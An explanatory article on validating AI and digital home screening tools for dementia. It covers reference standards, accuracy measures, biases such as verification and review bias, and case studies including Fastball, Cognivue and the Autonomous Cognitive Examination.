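# AI screening for dementia at home: validation, clinician oversight and user trust

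## What home screening for dementia is, and how it differs from diagnosis

Home screening for dementia uses software to estimate, outside a clinic, whether someone may have cognitive impairment. Some tools are memory tests on a phone. Others analyse recorded speech, log movement through a watch, record brain activity through a headset, or use a few drops of blood that the user posts to a laboratory. They usually report the estimate as a score or a risk category. A diagnosis is a clinician's judgement about whether a person is impaired, how severely, and from what cause.

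### Dementia, mild cognitive impairment and memory complaints

Dementia is a loss of cognitive ability severe enough to interfere with independent daily life, and many diseases cause it. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026) reports that 57 million people had dementia in 2021, with nearly 10 million new cases a year. Alzheimer's disease, in which the proteins amyloid and tau build up in the brain, may contribute to 60–70% of cases. Other causes include Lewy bodies (protein deposits inside nerve cells) and damage to the brain's blood vessels, and mixed forms are common.

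Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is measurable cognitive decline in people who remain largely independent in daily life. It affects roughly 20–24% of older adults, depending on the setting and the test, according to *Technological Advances in Detecting and Managing Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (Asif, Khan and colleagues, 2026). Only some people with MCI progress to dementia. *A passive and objective measure of recognition memory in mild cognitive impairment* (Stothart, Alderman and colleagues, 2025) cites progression rates of about 10–17% a year and 40–60% after four years for clinic patients whose main problem is memory ("amnestic" MCI).

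Some people worry about their memory but score normally when tested, which researchers call subjective cognitive decline. *The Characterisation of Subjective Cognitive Decline* (Jessen, Amariglio and colleagues) reports that these people have a higher risk of later MCI and dementia. They are unimpaired by definition, and they seem likely to be among the keenest users of a home test.

The line between mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and dementia depends on how well someone copes with daily life, which depends on more than cognition. *Biomarker‐Based Diagnosis and Care Pathways for Alzheimer's Disease* (Van Langenhove, Van Mossevelde and colleagues, 2026), a consensus statement by 31 Belgian experts, points out that people with the same cognitive profile can be disabled to different degrees because they differ in their earlier abilities, other illnesses, support and the complexity of their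 lives. So even an accurate memory score cannot separate MCI from dementia by itself.

### How a clinician reaches a diagnosis

A 2025 checklist for primary care from the Alzheimer's Association, a dementia charity based in the United States, divides the task into three judgements: the overall level of impairment, the pattern of symptoms, and the disease or condition behind them. The Belgian experts recommend much the same sequence. In practice it runs roughly like this:

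1. The clinician takes a history: what changed, when, how fast, and against what background of illness, mood and family history.
2. Someone who knows the person gives a separate account. Van Langenhove and colleagues consider this especially important because people in cognitive decline may lack insight into it. Relatives often describe changes in personality, sleep or competence that the patient has not noticed.
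3. The clinician gives a brief cognitive test. A fuller neuropsychological evaluation may follow, covering memory, attention, language, planning, spatial ability and social cognition.
4. The clinician checks daily function, for example whether the person still manages money and household tasks. This is where MCI and dementia part.
5. Blood tests help to find treatable contributors such as thyroid disease or vitamin B12 deficiency. If the clinician suspects untreated sleep apnoea, the Belgian advice is to treat it first and then test cognition again.
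6. A brain scan, preferably MRI, can reveal a tumour, a bleed, a build-up of fluid or damage from small strokes. If Alzheimer's disease remains a reasonable suspicion, the clinician can look for amyloid and tau in spinal fluid, on a PET scan or, increasingly, in blood.

Biomarker testing comes last in diagnosis because amyloid is common in people whose thinking is normal. Van Langenhove and colleagues report that about 16% of them have it at age 60 and a third by age 80. They also cite an estimate that a 65-year-old man with amyloid has a 21.9% lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia, compared with 12.9% for a man of the same age without it. They therefore advise against biomarker testing in people without objective cognitive decline, including people whose only symptom is worry about their memory.

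A blood test can also measure a protein correctly without showing what is causing a patient's symptoms. Bhatia and Khatak (2026), in *A positive Alzheimer’s blood biomarker is not a diagnosis*, describe an older patient with slowed walking, mild signs of parkinsonism, extensive small-vessel damage on MRI and a positive test for p-tau217, a form of tau that signals Alzheimer's pathology. Alzheimer's disease may be the main cause of that patient's symptoms, a contributor, or neither. The blood test that US regulators cleared in 2025 is intended to help clinicians evaluate people who already have symptoms. It is not intended for screening.

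### The short paper tests

The brief tests in step 3 are the clinical tests most like a phone app. Three of them appear throughout research on home tools: the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) and the Saint Louis University Mental Status examination (SLUMS). A member of staff gives each test in person, asking the patient to do tasks such as stating the date, recalling a list of words after a delay, subtracting numbers and drawing. The details below come from the Alzheimer's Association's *Validated Brief Cognitive Assessment Tools* (2026).

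| Test | Minutes | Maximum score | Score that suggests impairment | Validated remote version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSE | 5–10 | 30 | 23 or below | Yes |
| MoCA | 10 | 30, with one point added for 12 years of education or less | 25 or below | Yes, by telephone |
| SLUMS | 7 | 30 | 26 or below with high school education, 24 or below without | No |

The three are not interchangeable. Delayed recall of words earns up to five points on the MoCA and three on the MMSE. Someone who forgets every word but makes no other mistake scores 25 on the MoCA, which counts as possible impairment, and 27 on the MMSE, which does not. (The extra point for education would lift the MoCA score to 26 and clear that person too.)

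Evidence on brief cognitive tests is thinner than their long use suggests. Tampi, Rentz and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Practice Guideline on Cognitive Assessments*, note that structured tests detect impairment better than a clinician's unaided impression. But their review of ten brief tests, including the MoCA and SLUMS, found only 41 eligible studies. These covered so many combinations of test, setting and language that the results could be pooled in only three of 21 analyses, all for the MoCA. A developer who shows that an app agrees with a paper test has therefore compared it with a somewhat uncertain measure.

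### Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC

Suppose researchers give a home tool to 200 people whom clinicians have also assessed. They take the clinicians' conclusion as the truth, which makes it the reference standard. The counts here are invented:

| | Impaired | Not impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 40 | 15 |
| Tool clears | 10 | 135 |
| Total | 50 | 150 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool clears, here 135 of 150, or 90%. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, here 10%. The predictive value, which is the chance that a flagged user is impaired, depends on both sensitivity and specificity and on how common impairment is among the people tested.

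Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the cut-off. If the developer relaxes it so that the tool flags milder scores, sensitivity rises and specificity falls. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that the tool gives a randomly chosen impaired person a worse score than a randomly chosen unimpaired person. The 50 impaired and 150 unimpaired people form 7,500 such pairs. If the tool ranks the impaired person as worse in 6,600 of them, its AUROC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Even when the AUROC is good, someone must still choose the cut-off, which determines how many missed cases and false alarms users will get.

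### What the home tools measure

Phone and tablet tests are the home screening methods most directly based on paper tests. *A scoping review of remote and unsupervised digital cognitive assessments* (Polk, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) identified 23 tools that people can use without supervision. Users memorise pairs of faces and names, recall where an object stood in a room, or match symbols while being timed, and the device records their answers and reaction times. Repeating the tests allows new measures, such as how much people improve with practice. In one monthly test of faces and names, people with amyloid in the brain improved less than people without it, although all of them were cognitively unimpaired.

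That review covers studies of whether the tools could identify which people with normal cognition had Alzheimer's pathology. The results were modest. One widely studied battery, tested in 4,486 people, had AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.73. The tools may be better at recognising people who are already impaired, which is easier, but testing this requires separate studies. Many phone tests need no machine learning (software that learns from examples which patterns accompany a condition), because a fixed rule can count correct answers. Machine learning becomes useful when a task produces more measurements than a simple rule can combine.

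Speech agents, such as CognoMemory (formerly CognoSpeak), ask the user questions aloud or on a screen and record the replies. The content of speech carries information about memory, and its form carries information about language. For example, people with one variant of Alzheimer's disease struggle to find words and pause often. Machine learning usually transcribes the speech, then classifies the words, pauses and other features. Transcription errors can affect the classification.

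Passive tools require no test session. Phones and watches record walking, activity, sleep and similar data as people go about their day, and a model then searches the data for patterns or changes that accompany decline. These tools appeal because they record ordinary life continuously, but Polk and colleagues found very few studies that had used such data in people at the earliest stage of Alzheimer's disease.

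With a blood kit, the user pricks a finger, posts the sample and completes cognitive tests online, as in a University of Exeter study. A laboratory measures proteins such as p-tau217 in the blood. The online tests indicate how the person is thinking, which the blood sample cannot show. The laboratory measurement needs no machine learning, though a developer might use machine learning to combine the two results.

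#### Fastball

Fastball is a short test using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Researchers at the University of Bath developed it to measure recognition memory without asking people to recall anything.

The participant first sees eight pictures one at a time and names each aloud. They then watch a stream of 520 pictures, shown at three a second for just under three minutes. Every fifth picture is one of the original eight, so a familiar picture appears 0.6 times a second. If the brain distinguishes familiar pictures from new ones, a faint rhythm at that rate appears in the recording. The software uses a standard calculation, the Fourier transform, to split the recorded signal into its component frequencies. It then compares the signal's strength at 0.6 cycles a second and its multiples with the strength at neighbouring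 frequencies. The published analysis involves no machine learning.

Stothart and colleagues tested 53 people with MCI and 54 healthy older adults. EEG responses were weaker in the 33 people with amnestic MCI than in the healthy group, by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, that gap would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.67, so the two groups would overlap heavily. The paper reports group differences but not sensitivity or specificity. A plain recognition question after the stream also separated the groups, and among the patients it predicted scores on a standard memory test at least as well as the EEG did. The EEG measure's advantage was that it tracked memory without also tracking attention.

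This evidence does not establish two claims made about Fastball. The first is that it removes educational bias. That is plausible for a task with so few demands, but the healthy volunteers averaged 16 years of education and the amnestic group 12, and the researchers call for further studies to demonstrate the benefit. The second is the University of Bath's headline, *Early Alzheimer’s brainwave test detects memory decline years before diagnosis* (2025). The study followed people for one year, by which time six had progressed to Alzheimer's disease and two to vascular dementia. Their starting scores were lower, but there were too few cases for a statistical comparison, so the paper describes the difference as a trend.

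The same press release announced the first Fastball tests in people's homes. Its photograph shows a volunteer at home with Stothart beside him, rather than a person fitting a headset alone. The University of Bath says the next large study, of more than 1,000 patients, will take place in a working dementia clinic in Bristol. Join Dementia Research's *Could a 3-minute brainwave test transform Alzheimer’s diagnosis?* (2026) describes public use as still a long way off.

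Other EEG projects do use machine learning, and some report high accuracy. Asif and colleagues describe a neural network that identified MCI from EEG with 96% accuracy on a public dataset. They warn that many such figures come from small datasets collected at one site and are unlikely to be matched in tests elsewhere.

### One app, four uses

Screening means testing people who have no complaints. For example, a pharmacy might offer every customer over 65 an app that gives a ten-minute memory test and a score, including customers with no concerns about their memory. Most people in that group are unimpaired, so even a low false positive rate gives many people without the condition a positive result. The developer needs accuracy figures from older people who have not sought help, and someone needs to show that finding impairment this way benefits them. Clinics do something similar with paper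 tests. The Alzheimer's Association's *Implementing Brief Cognitive Assessments in Adults Aged 55 and Older* suggests that US clinicians consider one for everyone aged 65 or over at a Medicare annual wellness visit, and tells them to explain that a positive score is not a diagnosis.

Two years later, Ruth misses several appointments and her daughter is worried, so Ruth opens the same app. This is case finding, which means looking for impairment among people with complaints. The app has to separate people with MCI or dementia from those who are forgetful because they are depressed, sleeping badly or anxious about forgetting. A study that compares diagnosed patients with healthy volunteers cannot show whether the app can do this. Fastball's comparison group, for instance, had no memory complaints.

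Ruth's doctor then uses her score to decide whether she should see a specialist soon or wait. For triage, the evidence has to show that the score ranks people correctly and that those ranked lowest are not harmed by waiting. PREDICTOM, a European research project, already sorts people this way within a study. According to PREDICTOM's *AI-Powered Screening Tool Helps Identify People at Higher Risk of Dementia*, published in October 2026, 1,180 participants had completed home assessments by May. Software combined their risk factors with test performance adjusted for age, sex and education, and selected 189 people at higher risk and 202 at lower risk for possible further examination. In the group used to develop the model, adding the cognitive part raised the number of people identified as at elevated risk by 28%. The team has not yet checked the model against Alzheimer's biomarkers, so it is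 unknown whether those extra people have early disease.

The specialist diagnoses MCI, and Ruth takes the test every month to see whether she is getting worse. This works only if changes in her score reflect changes in her cognition, but she may also improve with practice or do badly after a poor night's sleep. A tool can separate groups well on one occasion and still be too erratic for monitoring. Among the tools that Polk and colleagues reviewed, agreement between repeated sessions ranged from 0.48 for one to above 0.9 for others, where 1 is perfect. Frequent short tests may help by averaging out bad days. TEMPO, a five-year project described in Penn State's *$16M NIH grant to develop, disseminate online tools for assessing dementia risk* (2026), is based on this idea and will track middle-aged people over hours, days and years.

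Names for these uses vary. Polk and colleagues, for example, count selecting people for biomarker tests as case finding, though it is closer to triage as described here. Who takes the test and what happens next matter more than the name.

### Why demand has grown, and what assurance means

According to an estimate given by the University of Bath, as many as one in three people with dementia in England have no diagnosis. New drugs have made early diagnosis more urgent. In 2025, European regulators approved lecanemab and donanemab for people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia due to Alzheimer's disease. Both drugs remove amyloid and modestly slow decline, but patients need proof that they have amyloid, as well as repeated MRI scans. People who reach a clinic late may have dementia that is too advanced for them to qualify.

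Van Langenhove and colleagues report that European health systems have too few diagnostic services and unequal access to expertise, and that full neuropsychological testing takes enough staff time to delay diagnosis. A home tool could shorten the wait for diagnosis if it helps clinics prioritize the people who most need assessment, but it could lengthen the wait if many unimpaired users arrive with a positive result and each needs the full work-up.

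Assurance here means evidence that a tool is safe to rely on for a stated use, not in general. Ruth's app might have it for monthly monitoring but not for screening at the pharmacy. The consequences of a mistake also matter. If PREDICTOM's software puts someone in the wrong group, the main effect is probably a less efficient study, but the same error in a health service could leave a person with early dementia among the last to be seen.

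## What a home test is checked against

An accuracy figure for a home tool depends on what the researchers took as the truth. A sensitivity of 90% might mean that the tool agreed with a seven-minute paper test, or that it agreed with specialists who had read a brain scan and interviewed a relative, which is much harder to achieve and stronger evidence. *Smartphone- and Tablet-Based Tools to Assess Cognition* (van den Berg, van der Landen et al., 2025) reviewed 37 phone and tablet tools. For 36 of them, researchers had compared scores with other tests or biomarkers, or between patient groups. Researchers had reported whether people score the same when they repeat the test for only 12 tools. No study had worked out what score, or what change in score, would matter clinically.

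### Impairment, dementia and Alzheimer's pathology

A home tool could be detecting impairment (poor performance for someone's age and education), the dementia syndrome (the pattern of symptoms, whatever its cause), or Alzheimer's pathology in the brain.

The three overlap less than one might expect. Aarsland, Sunde and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Alzheimer’s disease pathology in the community*, measured the blood marker p-tau217 in 11,486 Norwegians aged 58 and over. Clinicians also assessed the cognition of the 8,949 participants aged 70 or over, with these results:

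| Clinical status | Marker positive | Between cut-offs | Marker negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 60% | about 21% | 19% |
| MCI | 33% | about 26% | 41% |
| Unimpaired | 24% | about 26% | 50% |

Aarsland and colleagues estimate that, among people over 70, 9.8% have dementia with Alzheimer's pathology, 10.4% have mild cognitive impairment with it and 10% have it with normal cognition. A test that flagged everyone with dementia and nobody else would therefore have a sensitivity of only 32% (9.8 out of 30.2) when checked against the blood marker for that pathology. A test that detected the pathology perfectly would, if used to screen for dementia, wrongly flag almost a quarter of people with normal cognition.

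Altoida, a set of augmented-reality tasks that Polk and colleagues include in their review, distinguished people with amyloid from people without it with an AUROC of 0.76. Its scores correlated at 0.56 with a combination of standard cognitive tests. Neither result measures how well Altoida detects dementia.

Experts also disagree about what "Alzheimer's disease" means. The 2024 criteria from an Alzheimer's Association work group, summarised by Jack (2025) in *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer's Disease*, define the disease by its biology and not by symptoms. The International Working Group also requires symptoms, and regards people with positive biomarkers and normal cognition as only "at risk" (*From clinical judgment to biology*). A developer who advertises an app that "detects Alzheimer's" could mean either definition, and each requires different evidence.

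### Ranking the reference standards

The first four reference standards below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest for determining whether a person has MCI or dementia. Biomarkers are not ranked with them because they test for disease in the brain rather than for MCI or dementia itself.

| Reference standard | What agreement with it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
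| Another short test | The tool sorts people much as that test does | Whether the people it flags have MCI or dementia |
| A diagnosis the participant reports | The tool recognises people who already have a diagnosis | How it performs in people with undiagnosed impairment |
| A clinician's diagnosis | The tool finds people whom that clinician would diagnose | Who is right in borderline cases, where clinicians differ |
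| An expert panel's diagnosis | The same, with less dependence on one person's judgement | Anything that the patient's file is too thin to settle |
| Biomarkers of disease | The tool picks up Alzheimer's pathology | Whether the person is impaired, and whether the pathology is the reason |

A reported diagnosis is easy to collect because the participant only has to tick a box. But if a third of people with dementia have no diagnosis, as the estimate for England suggests, those people will tick "no" and join the healthy comparison group. A tool that correctly flags them will then appear to have made a mistake. People who do have a diagnosis probably also have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Van den Berg and colleagues excluded studies that relied on reported diagnoses. Doctors' reports also vary in quality. According to *The validity of dementia diagnoses in routinely collected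 electronic health records*, a review of UK research, asking a GP only whether a patient has dementia is likely to produce more errors than asking for the tests and prescriptions behind the diagnosis.

Clinicians who see the same information mostly agree about dementia but agree less about milder impairment. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Evaluation of a research diagnostic algorithm for DSM-5 neurocognitive disorders*, a neurologist and a psychiatrist independently read 29 case files. Kappa was 0.79 for dementia but 0.47 for mild disorders, with a wide margin of error. In *Neurological Disorders in Central Spain, Second Survey*, 27 neurologists read the same 30 medical histories. Kappa was 0.76 for sorting people into dementia, MCI and normal cognition, but only 0.34 for judging whether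 a case of dementia was mild.

Disagreement between clinicians about who has mild cognitive impairment (MCI) matters for home tools because developers usually aim them at mild impairment. If two competent clinicians often disagree, no tool can consistently agree with both. A study that uses one clinician's opinion as the truth will count some of that clinician's idiosyncrasies as the tool's errors, and a tool trained on those opinions may learn the same idiosyncrasies.

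Panels of experts reduce the problem. In the Norwegian survey that supplied the blood samples above, two experts judged each case, and a third joined them if they disagreed. *Incidence of dementia among individuals 70 years and older in Norway* reports that before starting, the experts rated 55 deliberately complicated cases, reached a kappa of 0.67 overall and 0.75 for dementia, and then discussed the results. Agreement can be higher with a more ordinary mix of cases. *High inter-rater reliability in consensus diagnoses and overall assessment* reports 88% agreement and a kappa of 0.835 between reviewers at seven sites of an Asian cohort study.

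Panels can diagnose dementia without meeting the patient. In India, trained interviewers collected test results and relatives' accounts, and three clinicians rated each file online. *Dementia ascertainment in India and development of nation‐specific cutoffs* reports that this process matched an in-person clinical assessment 90.8% of the time in an earlier check (kappa 0.75). A developer could therefore get panel diagnoses for a few hundred home users without sending each one to a specialist, although someone would still have to collect the information.

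Expert judgment can still be an unreliable standard if the question is too specific. In *Initial specialist validation of clinical decision support recommendations*, five neurologists rated how appropriate a digital test's recommendations were for particular patients. On individual concerns, such as parkinsonism, the median agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Biomarkers also have errors and grey zones. Depending on age, 13.5–27.6% of the Norwegians had p-tau217 levels between the two cut-offs, too high to rule out pathology and too low to confirm it. Aarsland and colleagues saw no good evidence that the marker rises with age in people without pathology. Six months later, *Age‐related increase in plasma p‐tau217 in amyloid‐beta–negative cognitively unimpaired individuals* (Mammel, Gonzalez‐Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reported such a rise. If that finding is right, a single cut-off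 for all ages will give some older people a false positive.

### Cognivue and SLUMS

Cognivue, a ten-minute computer test, was checked against another short test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2015 as an aid to assessing cognition. The FDA's summary of the evidence, which Innolitics reproduces in its database of device records, includes the full cross-tabulation of results, whereas many publications give only a headline percentage.

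The version of Cognivue in the file ran on a computer fixed to a cart, and staff entered the patient's details and gave instructions, so it was not a home tool. Patients turned a handle to move a wedge around a ring on the screen, following dots or finding letters, words, shapes and patterns of motion. The manufacturer tested it on 401 people aged 55 to 95 at 13 independent living communities, excluding people with poor vision in both eyes or poor dexterity in both hands. Home users would include some of these people, with nobody there to help them.

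The study compared Cognivue with SLUMS, one of the paper tests described earlier. Separate testers gave the two tests without knowing each other's results. The manufacturer had already set Cognivue's cut-offs in another 92 people, choosing the scores that best matched SLUMS. Scores up to 50 out of 100 counted as impaired and scores of 75 or more as unimpaired. Scores in between counted as intermediate, and clinicians should draw no conclusion from them.

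| | SLUMS impaired | SLUMS intermediate | SLUMS unimpaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cognivue impaired** | 60 | 14 | 2 | 76 |
| **Cognivue intermediate** | 34 | 46 | 8 | 88 |
| **Cognivue unimpaired** | 13 | 114 | 110 | 237 |
| **Total** | 107 | 174 | 120 | 401 |

Of the 107 people whose SLUMS scores indicated impairment, Cognivue put 60 in its impaired range, 34 in its intermediate range and 13 in its unimpaired range. Positive agreement was therefore 56%. Negative agreement was 95%, counting SLUMS's intermediate group as not impaired. The FDA uses "agreement" because "sensitivity" would imply that SLUMS results are correct, and parts of the summary call SLUMS a "non-reference standard".

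The file also gives a positive agreement of 82%. The manufacturer calculated this after excluding everyone who scored intermediate on either test, which removed 216 of the 401 people. Cognivue flagged 60 of the 73 remaining people with impaired SLUMS scores. The calculation is correct, but it applies only when both tests give a definite result, and someone taking the test cannot know beforehand whether that will happen. The figure also excludes the 34 people with impaired SLUMS scores and an intermediate Cognivue result, who would each still need to hear from a clinician.

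The middle column is more worrying for anyone who wants to find mild impairment. Cognivue gave an unimpaired result to 114 of the 174 people (66%) whom SLUMS placed in the intermediate band. The FDA's reviewers attribute the disagreement to people who scored 26 on SLUMS, one point short of the unimpaired range, which may explain part of it. But the intermediate band runs from 21 to 26 for people who finished high school, and the 13 people with impaired SLUMS scores and an unimpaired Cognivue result were not close to the unimpaired range on SLUMS.

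However, people's SLUMS categories often changed on a retest. When 358 people repeated both tests one to two weeks later, only 208 (58%) stayed in the same SLUMS category. The file seems to have swapped the labels for the two sessions, since it lists 175 of these people as unimpaired on SLUMS the first time, when only 120 of the full 401 were. If the labels are switched back, 120 people moved to a better category and 30 to a worse one. Of the 88 who had impaired scores in the first session, 40 no longer did in the second. Some of this improvement probably came from practice, and some from people who had an unusually bad day the first time doing better on the next test.

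Cognivue was more consistent than SLUMS, with 290 of 358 people (81%) staying in the same category on retesting, compared with 58% for SLUMS. This counts in its favour, but a consistent test can still be inaccurate. Cognivue's result matched that of SLUMS 54% of the time. Because SLUMS results varied so much on retesting, the study cannot show which test was wrong when the two differed. That would require a proper clinical assessment of the same people.

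### Why agreement does not carry over

It is tempting to use the short test as a bridge: the tool agrees with SLUMS, SLUMS tracks dementia, so the tool detects dementia. In the file, Cognivue and SLUMS scores have a correlation of 0.71, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Suppose that SLUMS also correlates at 0.70 with a clinician's rating of how free of dementia people are. (The 0.70 is hypothetical.) If *a* and *b* are these two correlations, the correlation between the tool and the clinician's rating can lie anywhere in this range:

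*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Here *ab* is 0.497 and the square root is 0.503, so the two correlations alone show only that the result lies between about zero and about 1.

Suppose that SLUMS scores depend equally on memory and on comfort with tests, and that these two qualities are unrelated. An app that measures only comfort with tests would correlate at 0.71 with SLUMS, the same as a pure measure of memory, even though the app's scores would have zero correlation with memory.

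A correlation of zero between Cognivue and dementia is unlikely in practice, because mental abilities tend to go together and dementia damages many of them. If SLUMS captured everything that connects Cognivue with dementia, their correlation would be the product of Cognivue's correlation with SLUMS and SLUMS's correlation with dementia, about 0.50. But Cognivue also measures things other than memory. Its scores correlated at 0.60 with how quickly people placed pegs using both hands, compared with 0.51 for SLUMS, and at 0.47 with their ability to see faint contrasts, compared with 0.30 for SLUMS. SLUMS had the stronger correlation with the last recall trial of a word-list test, at 0.62 compared with 0.53 for Cognivue. Differences in dexterity and vision may therefore explain some of the difference between high and low Cognivue scores.

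When a home test is checked against another test that is itself correlated with diagnosis, the indirect evidence gets stronger as the two correlations rise. A positive correlation between the home test and diagnosis is guaranteed only when the squares of those correlations add up to more than 1. Two correlations of 0.90 would guarantee at least 0.62, but few short tests are likely to reach 0.90, and comparing the home test directly with a diagnosis is simpler.

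### A test that copies its yardstick

The Autonomous Cognitive Examination achieved much better agreement than Cognivue, partly because it imitates the test its developers compared it with. That test is Addenbrooke's Cognitive Examination-3 (ACE-3), a longer paper test scored out of 100. The Autonomous Cognitive Examination runs on a tablet, presents 19 questions aloud and on screen, and scores the spoken answers and drawings automatically. Each scoring algorithm is designed to reproduce the marks a person would give for the corresponding ACE-3 question.

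*Machine Learning–Based Cognitive Assessment With The Autonomous Cognitive Examination* (Howard et al., 2025) compared this tablet test with paper tests in 46 patients from neurology clinics in Manitoba. Thirty-five took the ACE-3 and 11 took the MoCA. The ACE-3 patients followed a crossover design, taking the tablet and paper tests in random order, one to six weeks apart, so that practice would not always favour the same test. Agreement with ACE-3 scores was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.95). The tablet test distinguished impaired from unimpaired patients with an AUROC of 0.96.

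A clinician labelled each patient using the cut-offs of the ACE-3 and MoCA, and the AUROC of 0.96 was measured against those labels. It therefore mostly measures how well an automated version of the ACE-3 predicts whether someone will pass the ACE-3. This suggests that software can give and mark the test, but it does not show that the tablet test finds dementia as well as a clinician would.

The sample also looks little like the people who would use a home screening tool. Of the 46 patients, 14 had epilepsy, nine had MCI, seven had probable Alzheimer's disease and 16 were neurologically healthy. Only nine were 65 or older, although the researchers later added 20 older patients, whose scores correlated with the MoCA at 0.93. A physician was in the room throughout. The study was not blinded, and the researchers measured the test's performance in the same patients they had used to choose the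 best cut-off and the adjustment for age. The paper also reports its numbers inconsistently. Some parts describe 46 patients who completed a paper test, 11 of them the MoCA, while another describes 46 randomised patients, of whom 11 dropped out.

Another test from the same group, the Rapid Online Cognitive Assessment, asks for only three drawings: a cube, two overlapping infinity signs and a clock. *The Rapid Online Cognitive Assessment for the Detection of Neurocognitive Disorder* (2025) reports results from what appear to be the same 46 patients, again using the ACE-3 and MoCA cut-offs as the reference standard. The AUROC was 0.81. The test flagged 26 people, 10 of whom had passed the paper test. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable, because three drawings contain less information than 19 questions. But the less a test resembles the ones it is checked against, the more its measured accuracy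 can fall because it measures something different, even if that difference is useful for detecting dementia.

### What mixed groups can hide

An average over everyone tested can mislead, even when a tool only has to score an existing test. The Syndrom-Kurz-Test (SKT) is a German test of memory and attention with nine short parts. In *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment*, Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2025) used recordings of 158 people taking the SKT face to face with a psychologist at a memory clinic. Software transcribed the speech and scored seven of the parts, and the researchers compared its scores with the psychologists'.

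| Group | People | Correlation using human transcripts | Correlation using automatic transcripts | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 158 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Unimpaired | 68 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| MCI | 44 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Dementia | 46 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The correlation was 0.77 overall but only 0.51 among unimpaired people. Part of this gap arises because unimpaired people's scores fall within a narrow range, which lowers the correlation. A crude tool can do well in a mixed group just by recognising that people with dementia score much worse than healthy people. A relative could probably notice that difference without software, but early detection depends on smaller ones.

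The software also made mistakes that affected some groups more than others. In one part, people read out a sequence of letters under time pressure. Unimpaired people spoke quickly and fluently, and the transcription program produced repeated text that they had not said. If the scoring program recognised no valid letter, it treated the part as unanswered and recorded the maximum time of 60 seconds. That time was reasonable for someone with severe dementia, who might well have used the full minute, but not for a healthy person whose answer the transcription program had garbled. The correlation for this part was 0.74 across everyone and 0.18 among the unimpaired.

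Braun and colleagues changed the speech recogniser for that part and adjusted the scoring of two other parts. The overall correlation rose to 0.87, but reached only 0.68 among unimpaired people. Some of the gain relied on a therapist intervening during the test, which would not happen at home. In a separate experiment on a public collection of recordings, the researchers predicted dementia with up to 73% accuracy using only word counts and age. High accuracy on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything subtle about language.

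This study is also partly circular, because the researchers assigned people to the three groups by their SKT scores. It tests whether software can score the SKT, but not how well the SKT identifies dementia.

### Who gets the full assessment, and what the assessor knows

A strong reference standard can still produce misleading results if researchers apply it unevenly, a distortion called verification bias. Specialist assessment is expensive, so a study might send only people who test positive to a clinic. A similar gap would arise in ordinary use of a home tool, because people who get a reassuring score have little reason to see a doctor.

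In the invented study of 200 people from the previous section, the tool flagged 40 of 50 impaired people and 15 of 150 unimpaired people (sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%). If only the 55 flagged people get a full assessment, the researchers learn that 40 of them are impaired. They learn nothing about the 10 impaired people the tool missed, so they cannot calculate sensitivity. The UK review of health records describes a common design with the same limit. Researchers check only patients whose records already contain a dementia diagnosis, so they can estimate only how often a recorded diagnosis is right.

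Suppose the researchers also assess one in five of the 145 people whom the tool cleared. They would expect to find 2 impaired and 27 unimpaired people. If they combine these with the flagged group, sensitivity appears to be 40 out of 42, or 95%, and specificity 27 out of 42, or 64%. Counting each assessed person from the cleared group five times corrects both figures, but the estimate of missed cases then depends on just two impaired people. A better study would assess everyone, or a large random sample of those with negative results. PREDICTOM takes a step in this direction by selecting lower-risk as well as higher-risk participants.

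The tool's score also distorts the comparison when it influences the diagnosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* distinguishes two forms of this bias. With incorporation bias, the test result is part of the reference standard, which makes sensitivity and specificity look too high. With review bias, the assessor merely knows the result and may search harder for disease after a positive one.

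Suppose the clinicians in the invented study see the tool's result before they make a diagnosis. Influenced by it, they wrongly diagnose impairment in 5 of the 15 unimpaired people the tool flagged and dismiss the problems of 4 of the 10 impaired people it cleared. The tool has not improved, but its measured sensitivity rises from 80% to 88% (45 out of 51) and its specificity from 90% to 93% (139 out of 149) because nine people now have a wrong diagnosis that matches its result.

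Dementia research is especially prone to circular validation because diagnosing MCI or dementia requires some measure of cognition. If a clinic uses the MoCA to diagnose its patients, a study of the MoCA in those patients is partly circular, and so is a study of an app that copies the MoCA. The usual remedy is to withhold the tool's score, and the results of any closely related test, from the people who make the diagnosis.

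### What a study should report

The current reporting standard for studies like these is STARD-AI, which Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. It extends a 2015 checklist for diagnostic tests in general. More than 240 people helped decide its contents. According to *AUDIT-AI*, a study of software that detects AI-written text, 14 of STARD-AI's 40 items are new and four are modified.

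Following it does not make a study good. Researchers could complete every item and still have compared an app with nothing better than another short test. But the readers would be able to see it, because *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* asks researchers to report, among other things:

- what the reference standard was and why they chose it over the alternatives;
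- whether the people applying it knew the tool's result, and the reverse;
- how they handled indeterminate results and missing data;
- a cross-tabulation of the tool's results against the reference standard, with margins of error for the accuracy figures;
- how severe the condition was in those who had it, and what other diagnoses the remaining participants had;
- how much time passed between the tool and the reference standard;
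- how they developed the tool, and whether the participants resemble its intended users.

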